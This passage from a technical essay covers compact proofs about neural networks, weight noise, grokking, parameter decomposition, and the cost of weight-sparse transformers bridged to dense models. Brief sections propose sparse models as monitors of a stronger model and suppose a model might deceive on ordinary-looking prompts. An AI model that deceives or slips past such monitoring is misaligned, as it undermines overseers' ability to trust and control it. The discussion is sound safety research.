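bits. A weight of 0.5 takes 6.1 bits if it tolerates noise of only 0.01, and 2.8 bits if it tolerates noise of 0.1. A weight with an average of 0 and noise of 1 takes no bits at all, because it is exactly what the receiver expected. Training therefore pushes weights that the network doesn't need towards this state, where they are easy to identify and delete. Hinton and van Camp could calculate the loss exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, from 2011, extended the method to most kinds of network and reported that a simple pruning rule could then remove a large share of the weights.

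Noise on the activations limits information too. If a signal of typical size *s* reaches a neuron along with bell-shaped noise of size *n*, it can convey at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{n^2}\right)$$

bits per run. A signal ten times as strong as the noise conveys up to 3.3 bits, and a signal a tenth as strong conveys about 0.007. A mechanism that depends on the weak signal will be of almost no use in training, so nothing maintains it. This is how noise might suppress the many tiny effects that explanations leave over.

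However, a network can get around the limit in two ways. It can strengthen the signal with larger weights, which is why researchers usually combine noise with weight decay. It can also send the same signal through many neurons. If 100 neurons each carry a signal of 0.01 with independent noise of 0.1, the total signal is 1, and the total noise is also only 1 because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of neurons. Noise therefore favours strong or redundant mechanisms, and redundancy makes a mechanism less sparse.

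Experiments on whether noise makes representations cleaner have had mixed results. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that noise and sparsity-inducing regularization can cause a single neuron to respond to several unrelated concepts. In the mechanism *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes, a neuron may line up with two concepts by chance early in training, and further training reinforces the overlap, even when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

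*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training, which exposes a network to a kind of worst-case noise, reduced superposition only when the task was hard for the size of the network. When the task was easy, the networks used their spare capacity to represent more features. These results contradict an earlier hypothesis that adversarial training should always reduce superposition because overlapping concepts are easier to disturb.

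Noise also doesn't make any weight exactly zero. After training with noise of 0.01, weights much smaller than that may have no function, but a proof has to include them until someone rounds them off. DeMoss and colleagues do round their networks' weights, but only to measure how compressible the networks are. They accept any rounding that changes the training loss by less than 1. If the original network almost always gave the right answer a probability near 100 percent, the rounded one may give it only about 37 percent on average. This tolerance is good enough for comparing networks but probably too loose for deployment.

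### How regularization clears out memorized answers

Some of what an explanation of a network fails to account for may be memorized training examples. The clearest evidence that regularizers can remove this memorization comes from grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and then, much later, suddenly starts to answer new questions correctly.

DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113, using 20 or 30 percent of the 113² = 12,769 pairs of inputs. For addition, the training set has about 2,550 answers of 6.8 bits each, or about 17,400 bits in total. Memorizing the answers doesn't reduce the total description length, because they take the same number of bits in the weights as in the data. A general rule takes the same number of bits however many pairs there are.

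They measured complexity by rounding the weights, replacing matrices with low-rank versions where that saved space, and running the result through an ordinary file compressor. The regularized networks became more complex while they memorized the training set, then less complex as they began to answer new questions correctly. The unregularized networks also memorized the training set, but they stayed complex and never learned the rule. Combining spectral entropy, weight noise and weight decay made networks more compressible than using weight decay alone.

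In a 2023 study of modular addition, Nanda and colleagues described how a network moves from memorized answers to a general rule. The mechanism for the rule grows gradually while the network still relies on memorized answers. Weight decay then removes the memorized answers, and test accuracy jumps during this removal. This happens because the weights that store the memorized answers stop lowering the loss once the rule gives the same answers, but they still add to the weight decay penalty.

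This helps a proof by leaving one mechanism to explain instead of two, but it doesn't remove every kind of remainder. The networks studied by Yip and colleagues also learned a general rule for modular addition, but their bounds were loose, mainly because the neurons were unevenly spaced. That unevenness has little effect on the loss or the size of the weights.

The measurements also show why noise is hard to tell from structure. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed the weights without rounding them first, the file size hardly changed during training, because most of it was random noise. Rounding and low-rank approximation improved the compression by a factor of 30 to 40. But no general procedure can decide whether a set of numbers is random or follows an undiscovered pattern, so a compressed file gives only an upper limit on a network's complexity.

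### Guarantees from short descriptions

A short description does yield one kind of guarantee. With probability 1 − δ over the random choice of *n* training examples, the error *R* on new examples satisfies

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{K + 2\log K + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat R$ is the error on the training examples and *K* is the network's description length. The idea is that there are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the training data by luck.

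DeMoss and colleagues got the best values of this bound with their combined regularizer, but the bound was still vacuous for every network. With about 2,550 training examples, the square root is below 1 only if *K* is below about 5,000 bits, or roughly 600 bytes. Even a non-vacuous bound would give only a statistical guarantee about average error on similar data, and a test on fresh examples gives the same kind of guarantee without the penalty for *K*.

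*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) describes a way to transmit a trained network without writing down its weights. A sender transmits the training labels to a receiver in blocks. After each block, both train the same network on the labels so far and use it to predict the next block, so the sender only has to transmit corrections. Once the receiver has all the labels, it can reproduce the final network. The regret is the total number of bits sent minus the number that the final network would have needed to encode the same labels. The paper proves that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights.

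The regret had correlations of 0.9 or higher with the gap between training and test error on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. This supports the view that compression and generalization go together. However, the regret is measured on trained networks and doesn't change how they are trained.

A short description of the weights may contribute little to a proof. The description is short here because the receiver already has the architecture, the random initialization, the training procedure and the inputs, and reruns the training. A verifier who knows how to reproduce the weights still doesn't know what outputs they give on untested inputs.

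### Compressing the network and compressing the proof

Gross told Filan that compact proofs compress the record of running a network on every input, which is different from finding the shortest description of the network. Running every input takes work proportional to the number of weights times the number of inputs. Gross wants a good explanation to take work closer to the sum of the two, with one pass over the weights and one over the data. With a million weights and a billion inputs, the product is 10^15 and the sum is about 10^9. Shrinking the network a hundredfold lowers the product only to 10^13, so the larger saving comes from not repeating the whole computation for each input.

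A network can therefore become larger and easier to prove things about at the same time. Gross's example is a network with a much wider hidden layer in which only a few neurons are active at once. Suppose 100,000 neurons with 20 nonzero weights each replace a dense layer of 1 million weights, all of which matter for every input. The new layer has 2 million weights, but if only 50 neurons are active on any one input, the active part uses only 1,000 weights. The description is at least twice as long, but each input takes up to a thousand times less work, as long as the proof can establish with little computation which 50 neurons are active.

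The shortest descriptions can also leave out the mechanism. If a network always outputs the largest of its inputs, then "it computes the maximum" completely describes its behaviour but, as Gross pointed out, not how the network produces it. Someone who wants to check the statement against the weights still has to run the network on every input or find the mechanism.

A short description of a network's weights helps shorten a proof about the network when the pattern that makes the description short also simplifies the calculation, as zeros, low rank and repeated values do. Other short descriptions may not help. For example, a random number generator can produce a billion weights from a short program and a 128-bit seed, but the weights look random, and the errors in a worst-case proof compound just as they would for truly random weights. A short proof also doesn't require a short description.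 A table of all 12,769 answers to addition modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, far more than the rule itself, but a program can check every entry in an instant.

### Decomposing the weights without retraining

Parameter decomposition applies the idea of description length to a network that has already been trained. It changes nothing about the network and belongs to analysis. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the weights of a network as a sum of components and train the components to meet three conditions:

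- They add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible are needed for any one input.
- Each is simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank and it involves few layers.

Together, these conditions are meant to give a short description of the mechanisms the network uses on each input. This is closer to what a proof requires than a short description of the whole network, because a network may have thousands of components but use only a few on any one input.

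Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks with known mechanisms. The first stores more inputs than it has internal dimensions, the second computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and the third spreads such functions over several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all three with small errors.

The version that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a language model uses rank-one pieces, each inside a single weight matrix. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition. Many pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads, which an analysis of one head at a time would miss. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to edit by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected.

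A separate term, Δ, holds whatever the pieces fail to capture, so the total still equals the original weights. A proof would have to treat Δ like any other unexplained remainder. The method also learns from sampled text which pieces matter for which inputs, and a proof would have to establish this for every input in the class. Gross nevertheless told Filan that parameter decomposition and crosscoders come closest to explanations that a verifier could check with about one pass over the weights. He added that this would be true of crosscoders only if their features didn't interact, which they do.

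### Short descriptions and readable ones

Bushnaq and colleagues note that a short description of the parameters is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. The length of a description also depends on the code used. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out that the classical theory assumes every setting of the weights gives a different function, which isn't true of neural networks. For example, reordering the neurons in a 512-neuron layer doesn't change the function, but a code that records their order uses about 3,900 bits to do so.

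*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) examines when compression makes a network easier to understand. The paper is theoretical, with no experiments. It splits the length of an explanation into two parts. The first is the number of bits needed to describe the network's components and how they connect, which a program can measure. The second is the number of bits needed to relate those components to human concepts, which depends on the reader.

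Rewriting a network more compactly, without changing what it computes, shortens the whole explanation only if the first part shrinks by more than the second part grows. Suppose new components reduce the first part from 10,000 bits to 6,000 but are so unfamiliar that the second part grows from 2,000 bits to 7,000. The total rises from 12,000 bits to 13,000, so the more compressed network is harder to explain. Splitting components into ever smaller pieces has a similar drawback, since each piece gets simpler but the diagram of connections grows.

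Gauderis and colleagues require an explanation to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct each component from it. This rules out "it computes the maximum" as an explanation of a whole transformer. But they allow a small error in each component, so a verifier would still have to bound the combined effect.

Gauderis and colleagues also prove that compression always makes networks easier to interpret if the code gives shorter descriptions to more interpretable networks. This follows almost directly from the assumption, and designing such a code requires already knowing which networks people find easy to interpret. Sparse and low-rank networks are plausible guesses. Gauderis and colleagues cite weight-sparse transformers among the evidence that compression often makes networks more interpretable in practice, but Drori found unfaithful circuits in such transformers, which is a reason for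 caution.

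## What is lost in capability and compute

Image classifiers trained to be easier to verify lost little accuracy on handwritten digits but a great deal on colour photographs. Weight-sparse transformers predict text less well than dense models with the same number of weights, and they need far more computation to predict it equally well. So far, nobody seems to have kept these transformers' circuits readable above a modest size.

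### Loss against circuit size

Gao and colleagues measure capability by the loss on Python code, and readability by the average number of edges per circuit across their 20 tasks. The models they plot have losses of roughly 0.9 to 1.3 and circuits averaging about 500 to 4,000 edges. A model with a loss of 0.9 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 41 percent, compared with about 27 percent at a loss of 1.3.

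They varied the number of nonzero weights (L0) and the total number of weights, which they raised by making the model wider without adding layers. One set of experiments used four sizes of model, with these shares of nonzero weights at the lowest and highest L0:

| Total weights | 0.9 million nonzero | 14.8 million nonzero |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 million | 1 in 8 | Not possible |
| 29.7 million | 1 in 32 | 1 in 2 |
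| 118.8 million | 1 in 128 | 1 in 8 |
| 475.1 million | 1 in 512 | 1 in 32 |

For a model of fixed size, lowering L0 makes the circuits smaller but the loss worse. Changing L0 therefore moves the model along the capability-interpretability frontier, the set of best available combinations of loss and circuit size. Widening the model at a fixed L0 improves both loss and circuit size, so it shifts the frontier.

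It makes sense that width helps with both. With L0 fixed, doubling the width halves the average number of connections per neuron and gives training more places to put them. Specifying the positions of 0.9 million nonzero weights takes about 4 million bits in the smallest model and 9.7 million in the largest, by the formula for listing positions. The larger model can therefore store more information in those positions without giving a proof more nonzero weights to handle.

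More training data does not have the same effect. Gao and colleagues found that it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Leaving part of the model dense can also recover some capability. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that Drori's story models combine a sparse core with a dense output layer, and that this recovers more capability than making everything sparse. But a dense output layer connects every channel to every word in the vocabulary, and a worst-case proof would have to include all those connections.

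### Why zeros take so much computation

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Much of the extra compute probably goes to multiplying by zero. In the model with 475.1 million weights, of which 0.9 million are nonzero, an ordinary matrix multiplication does 512 multiplications for every one that affects the result.

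Skipping the zeros is difficult on current hardware. Graphics processors get most of their computing power from tensor cores, which multiply dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the tensor cores perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose cores. A tensor core can skip a block only if every weight in it is zero. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, at random positions, a block of 64 by 64 weights contains about four nonzero weights on average, and fewer than 2 percent of blocks are empty.

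The general-purpose cores can fetch the nonzero weights one at a time. Because these cores are about 16 times slower than tensor cores, this could save time only if fewer than one weight in 16 were nonzero. Fetching scattered numbers also takes extra time, which lowers the threshold further. Gao and colleagues found that this method was faster when less than 1 percent of the weights were nonzero. If the running time below that point falls in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 would run about ten times faster this way than on tensor cores, but it would still need 10 to 100 times as much compute as a dense model.

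Tensor cores also support a compromise in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. In theory this can at most double the speed, and the gains Gao and colleagues measured were generally smaller.

They consider part of the hardware disadvantage fundamental. A chip built for sparse models would need wiring that can carry any weight to any multiplier, and a chip for dense models can use that space for more multipliers. They therefore say weight-sparse models of this kind cannot match the efficiency of dense matrix multiplication.

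Training also takes extra compute, which Gao and colleagues think engineering could reduce. Each layer needs three matrix multiplications per training step. One computes the layer's output, one passes the error signal back to the previous layer, and one computes how each weight should change. The first two involve the sparse weights. The third multiplies two dense matrices, because it calculates a gradient for every weight, including those at zero. If all three take equally long, eliminating the time spent on the first two would speed up training only threefold. Gao and colleagues suggest estimating which weights will survive the next cut, or updating the set of surviving weights only after many steps, so that training could skip the other gradients.

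The optimizer also uses memory for weights that are zero. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, which comes to 950 million numbers for the largest model in the table, even when only 0.9 million of its weights are nonzero. When Gao and colleagues kept only the most important averages, training got noticeably worse. An optimizer that stores less might avoid this problem.

Removing weights gradually is another obstacle, because a model that is still mostly dense can't benefit from sparse multiplication. This may be easier to fix, since removing the weights within the first few steps led to a similar final loss in some experiments.

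Many neurons also die during training. They stop responding to any input, so the computation spent on them is wasted. To keep more neurons alive, Gao and colleagues made each one keep at least four nonzero weights. But this requirement made the loss worse, and they are not sure they would use it again. They hope for better ways to restart dead neurons.

The researchers left out many possible improvements because rewriting their code would have slowed their research. The range of 100 to 1,000 therefore applies to an experimental system. A careful implementation should do better, by an unknown amount, but the hardware disadvantage would remain.

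### The limit on readable size

A developer with enough money might accept these losses to get a large readable model, but nobody seems to have built one yet. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The limit is partly due to compute. If one weight in 512 were nonzero, a model with 50 million nonzero weights would have 25.6 billion weights in total, and the current method would have to train all of them. Some nodes still mix several concepts. Gao and colleagues think much wider models, with millions of channels instead of thousands, might fix this. In a transformer with one million channels and the usual four times as many neurons, a single feed-forward layer would have 8 trillion possible connections. Training it would be feasible only with a method that never stored the zero weights.

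More efficient sparse training may still not make capable models readable. Gao and colleagues expect that even under optimistic assumptions, circuits for complex behaviour in these models would be extremely large, and people might need automated tools to understand them. They also raise a more pessimistic possibility, that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Sparse training would then have to give up either capability or readability.

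Their long-term aim is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and about 300 billion tokens, needed about 3 × 10^23 operations. Weight-sparse training would multiply this by 100 to 1,000, which would take 100,000 H100 chips between nine days and three months at 40 percent of their peak speed. A few companies could afford this, but the calculation assumes that the multiplier stays the same for a model thousands of times larger than those tested.

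In *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, Leo Gao, who led the project, sets a nearer goal of building an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's much smaller model from 2018. He argues that studying it would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2, so a method that can't scale to the largest models may still be worth pursuing. This argument supports using sparse models as research tools and doesn't require anyone to deploy them. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls the need to train a new model a downside, which he accepts because the approach makes the circuits clean.

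### Attempts to lower the cost

Research on faster sparse multiplication mostly concerns models that are much less sparse, or sparse in a different way. In *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study language models in which about half the weights are zero. They write that no earlier program for sparse multiplication was faster than dense multiplication at that level. Their program is faster than dense multiplication on processors with high-bandwidth memory, and it runs whole models up to 1.41 times as fast as an earlier sparse system.

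Sparse matrices also need memory to store the positions of their nonzero weights. According to *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (2026), a standard sparse format takes 1.5 times as much memory as the dense matrix when half the weights are nonzero. On a small graphics processor, programs for the most irregular patterns of zeros were slower than dense multiplication even with most of the weights removed. Memory should be less of a problem for very sparse transformers. If storage grows in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, a matrix with one nonzero weight in 1,000 would take about 0.3 percent of the dense memory.

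Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models whose weights were dense but whose feed-forward activations were over 99 percent zeros, with little effect on performance. For models with billions of parameters, their programs sped up running the model by up to 20.5 percent and training it by up to 21.9 percent. These gains are far smaller than the share of zeros might suggest, partly because determining which neurons are active requires doing one of the three multiplications in each feed-forward layer in full.

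The trade-off may also be milder for activation sparsity. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many feed-forward neurons can be active at once and finds a power law linking width, sparsity and loss, which suggests that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity. For attention, Draye, Lei and colleagues report in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that they cut the connections in already trained models to about 0.4 percent of the original number while keeping the original loss.

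Mixtures of experts suit the hardware better because they skip whole blocks of weights. Gao and colleagues hope to combine them with sparse weights, and expect the combination to improve both readability and speed. A model that uses only some of its weights on each token might be able to have more nonzero weights overall without mixing concepts.

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tests a related design. Each layer has 768 small experts and uses 38 of them for each token. Each expert reads all 768 channels of the residual stream but writes to only one, whereas an expert in a standard mixture writes to all of them. This is equivalent to fixing the other output weights at zero, and because those zeros never move, the hardware doesn't have to store those weights or multiply by them.

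Mankash and colleagues trained two models of each type on 10 billion tokens. They scored readability by having a language model describe what each output channel responds to and then test the description on new passages. The score is higher if a channel's own description fits it better than other channels' descriptions do.

| Design | Total weights | Multiplications per token | Loss | Readability |
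|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 133.2 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Wide experts | 274.2 million | 133.4 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |
| Standard experts | 363.7 million | 137.8 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |

The wide experts beat the dense model on both measures with almost the same computation per token, though they take 2.6 times as much memory. So readability doesn't always require a hundredfold increase in compute. But a developer would more likely compare the wide experts with standard experts, which have a loss about 0.2 lower. The readability score also measures a weaker property than having a small circuit. Every expert still reads all 768 channels through dense weights, and a worst-case proof would have to bound their combined effect.

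Sparser routing may itself make experts easier to describe. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examined three ordinary mixture-of-experts models and found the best descriptions in the one that uses the smallest share of its experts per token, about 6 percent. But with only three models, some other difference between them could explain this.

None of these results lowers the figure of 100 to 1,000 for transformers with nearly all their weights at zero, and nobody seems to have published a measurement that does.

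### Paying for a weaker but verifiable model

Gross thought developers might accept considerable sacrifices in very high-stakes uses. If a failure would kill people or lose billions of dollars, it could be reasonable to accept extra computation and somewhat lower ability in exchange for a proof that rules the failure out.

This assumes that the task is narrow enough for a model with tens of millions of nonzero weights, and that someone can specify exactly what counts as a failure. But if people can specify the whole task exactly, they may not need a neural network, since they could write an ordinary program and verify that. The best candidates are small tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as recognizing one type of dangerous request in free text.

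The buyer must also be willing to pay for the extra compute. For a small model, training is affordable. By the same rule of thumb, a dense model with 10 million weights takes about 2 × 10^18 operations to train on 35 billion tokens. If the sparse model took a thousand times as many, a single H100 could train it in about two months. Running the model could be harder to afford. If an answer from the dense model costs a hundredth of a cent, an answer from the sparse one would cost between 1 and 10 cents. That is trivial for a decision that someone makes ten times a day, but not for a service that answers a billion questions a day.

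Besides costing more money, a model that is easier to verify can be less accurate. Suppose a dense model got 99.9 percent of test cases right, and a weaker sparse model comes with a proof that it gets at least 95 percent right. A buyer who cares about average accuracy should choose the dense model, because the proof allows up to 50 times as many errors as the tests found. The proof is worth more only if it covers the specific failure the buyer fears. Such a proof is not yet available, since no bound exists for a complete weight-sparse transformer, and Drori found that some of the circuits are not accurate descriptions of the models they come from.

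The main objection to verifiable models is that developers will deploy stronger ones anyway. OpenAI states that dense models are fundamentally more efficient to deploy. A company that charged 100 times as much for the same ability would lose most of its customers unless a regulator or an insurer required verification. The objection seems decisive for general-purpose assistants, because even a regulator could not require a verifiable version of a frontier model while nobody knows how to make one.

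The objection is weaker when the sparse model works alongside the strong one, for example as a monitor that checks its outputs. Suppose a dense monitor would need a thousandth of the strong model's computation. A sparse monitor of equal ability would need 100 to 1,000 times as much as the dense one, which would add 10 to 100 percent to the strong model's computation. Some developers might accept this for their most dangerous applications if such a small model could judge the outputs well enough.

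Gao and colleagues also suggest training a sparse model to match a frontier model only on an important type of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, and using it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The developer would keep the frontier model and use extra compute only for the behaviour under study. A commenter on *an ambitious vision for interpretability* argues that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. That difficulty applies to this proposal too.

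## Whether the results carry over to normally trained models

Nearly all language models that people use are dense, so findings about weight-sparse transformers matter most if they also apply to dense ones. They might apply because dense models use the same mechanisms as sparse ones, because a sparse model can stand in for a particular dense model, or because researchers can make an already trained dense model sparse.

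If sparse and dense models share mechanisms, studying the sparse one would only show researchers what to look for in the dense one. A sparse stand-in could help verify the dense model itself, but only if someone proved how much the two can differ. Making the dense model sparse produces a new model, which developers would have to deploy instead of the original.

### Shared mistakes

The sparse model's bracket circuit averages its signal over the whole text, so the model closes long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues found that dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, and they conclude that the weakness is not peculiar to weight-sparse models.

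Tokens that are hard for a sparse model are mostly hard for a dense one too. The correlation between their losses on individual tokens is about as strong as that between two dense models that differ only in their random initialization.

Both results fit the idea that the models share mechanisms, but neither would be surprising if the mechanisms differed. The correlation partly reflects the training text, because some tokens are hard for any model to predict, such as the name a programmer gives a new variable, and others are easy for every model, such as the colon after `else`. The comparison with two dense models doesn't show whether the mechanisms are shared either, because networks with different random starts can have different mechanisms. The 100 networks all learned to combine rearrangements of five objects almost perfectly, but the same explanation fitted only 55 of them.

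A dense model could also fail on long lists without averaging over all tokens. Suppose it has an attention head that gives each open bracket a score of 4 and every other token a score of 0. Two open brackets get 86 percent of the attention in a 20-token text, but only 31 percent in a 250-token text. The signal fades as the text gets longer, even though the head favors brackets over other tokens. The dense model may instead fail because it saw few long nested lists in training.

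Gao and colleagues report the dense result only for long lists. Trying the other attack on the sparse model, a stray `[` in an earlier comment, would help distinguish these possibilities, because it should cause errors in a model that averages over the whole text but not in one that counts brackets only within the current statement. It would be even stronger evidence to find a channel in a dense model that carries the nesting depth and show that mistakes appear when its value drops too low, as Gao and colleagues did for the sparse model.

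Gao and colleagues want to study larger sparse models because they find it plausible that transformers of all kinds learn the same recurring circuit patterns. The list experiment supports a more modest use of sparse models, since studying one led the researchers to a weakness in dense models that they might not otherwise have looked for.

### How a bridge links two models

Gao and colleagues train a sparse model together with a set of bridges that link it to one particular dense model. Each bridge is a pair of maps, an encoder and a decoder, between the two models' residual streams at one depth, with a bridge before every attention layer and every feed-forward layer. The encoder multiplies the dense model's stream by a matrix and keeps only the largest entries to predict the sparse model's stream. The decoder is a single matrix that maps the sparse model's stream back to the dense model's.

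This resembles a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Here, though, the dictionary entries are the channels of a working model, so one can follow how each channel affects the next layer.

The dense model is already trained. The new training adjusts the sparse model and the bridges to lower four quantities:

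- The sparse model's ordinary loss on text.
- The translation error of each encoder and decoder, relative to the size of the activations.
- The error of mixed runs that start in the dense model. The program runs the dense model up to some layer, encodes its stream, and lets the sparse model finish.
- The error of mixed runs that start in the sparse model, decode its stream at some layer, and finish in the dense model.

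The last two compare the final probabilities with those of the dense model running alone. If $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ are the dense and sparse streams at layer *i*, $f_i$ and $g_i$ the encoder and decoder, $y^d$ the dense model's prediction, and $D_i$ and $S_i$ the remaining layers of each model, the two terms are

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\, S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\big) + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\, D_i(g_i(h_i^s))\big)$$

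KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

The mixed runs matter because a translation can be accurate overall and still lose the one detail that the next layer needs. A mixed run would then end in a wrong prediction, and training would correct the translation. Ideally, training would cover every possible mixture. Two four-layer models have eight attention and feed-forward layers each, so there are 2^8 = 256 ways to take each layer from one model or the other. Gao and colleagues use only the 16 runs that switch between models once.

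### Steering a dense model through a sparse one

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense one. They took two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the kind of opening quote, and calculated the difference in the channel's value between them at every token. They multiplied this difference by the channel's row in the bridge to get a change to the dense model's activations, then applied that change at strengths from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference).

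In one experiment, the channel encodes whether a string began with a single or double quote. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a string that began with a double quote and pushed the channel towards its single-quote value. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

The other experiment used a second sparse model, bridged to the same dense model. The next token should be a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. Gao and colleagues changed a channel that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. When the prompt ended in `return True`, pushing the channel towards its `while True` value made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, but the probability rose less steeply than in the first experiment. They describe this as partially editing the dense model's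 representation.

So in these two cases, a readable channel in the sparse model corresponds to something in the dense model that influences the expected output. This doesn't show that the dense model works the same way. The decoder learns to reproduce the dense model's activations, so it would probably learn a direction for "single or double quote" however the dense model computed that distinction. Gao and colleagues also chose both channels by hand and call the work preliminary.

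### The error bound that a proof would need

Suppose someone proved that a sparse model always closes strings correctly. Extending the proof to the dense model would require a bound τ on how much any output score can differ between the two models on any input the proof covers, as with a pruned network and its original. The right answer's lead can shrink by up to 2τ, so a lead of 5 is guaranteed to stay positive if τ is 1, but not if τ is 3.

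Gao and colleagues don't provide such a bound. The quantities they train on are averages over sampled text, which can be small even if the two models differ greatly on some inputs. A mean divergence of 0.01 could come from a divergence of 10 on one input in a thousand and none on the rest. If the dense model is certain of the next token on that input, the sparse model gives the same token a probability of 0.005 percent.

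One way to derive τ is to compare the models one layer at a time. Starting from the sparse model's stream, one can either run the sparse layer and then decode the result, or decode first and then run the dense layer. Let $\delta_i$ be the largest possible distance between the two results at layer *i*, over all inputs in the class. Let $K_i$ be the largest factor by which the dense layers after *i* can magnify a difference. Apart from similar terms for the embeddings and the output matrix, the final scores can then differ by at most

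$$\tau \le \sum_i K_i\,\delta_i$$

Suppose every $\delta_i$ is 0.01, there are eight layers, and each dense layer can at most triple a difference. The sum is 0.01 × (1 + 3 + 9 + … + 2,187), or about 33, far larger than any plausible lead. The real difference would usually be much smaller, since layers seldom magnify a difference as much as they could. But calculating $\delta_i$ and $K_i$ requires a worst-case analysis of the dense layers, including all their small weights, and the sparse model was supposed to make that analysis unnecessary.

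### Bridging only one kind of behaviour

Gao and colleagues propose matching a frontier model on only one kind of behaviour, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. This would also use bridges, and they say it might not allow anyone to reverse-engineer the model's behaviour in general.

A narrow domain would make an error bound easier to prove, since $\delta_i$ and $K_i$ would have to hold only for inputs inside it. But someone would have to define the domain exactly. For refusal, it could be all prompts that fit a list of templates for dangerous requests, although real users would phrase many requests differently. The domain for deception is harder to define, because a model might deceive on ordinary-looking prompts. The sampled examples might also never trigger the mechanism that matters most, and training would then not push the bridged model to learn it.

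### Making a trained model's attention sparse

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) change the dense model itself instead of training a second one. They reduce the number of links between tokens and leave the number of nonzero weights unchanged. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

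In ordinary attention, every token gets at least a little attention from every later one, because the exponential in the formula is never zero. Draye and colleagues add a gate to each link. The gate from token *i* to an earlier token *j* is open with probability

$$P(A_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key that the head already computes and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A closed gate passes exactly nothing. The gates need no new weights, so training can start from the original model's weights. A standard method for random on-off choices provides the gradients.

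Training then minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss, CE, at or below a target τ (here a loss and not an error bound):

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\theta} \;\Big[\, \sum_l \mathbb{E}|A_l| + \lambda\,(\mathrm{CE} - \tau) \Big]$$

Here θ denotes the model's weights, and $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer *l*. λ falls when the loss is below the target, so training closes more gates, and grows when the loss rises above it, so training repairs the predictions. This adjustment removes the need to choose the penalty's strength in advance. An extra term that keeps the predictions close to the original model's made training more stable.

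Draye and colleagues applied this to two models:

| | GPT-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| What training changed | All weights | A small low-rank addition to the weights |
| Loss of the original | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention links kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, so they are slightly worse than the originals. For OLMo, the typical probability of the correct next token falls from about 10.5 to 10.1 percent, but the model largely kept its performance on standard benchmarks. In a 64-token text, a head can make 2,080 links, counting those from a token to itself. 0.22 percent of these is about five, so most tokens receive nothing from a given head.

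Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on links. Both added correctly, but the ordinary model spread information about every digit over all positions. In the penalized model, the first layer attended to the two digits being added, and the next layer attended to the carried digit only when there was one.

For the language models, they ranked attention heads and links by how much each affects the answer to a task, then counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90 percent of the right answer's lead over a wrong one. When GPT-2 repeats a string of letters, the original model needs 61 heads and the sparse one 9. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The tasks included copying the right name from earlier in a sentence and, for OLMo, completing the documentation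 of a Python function.

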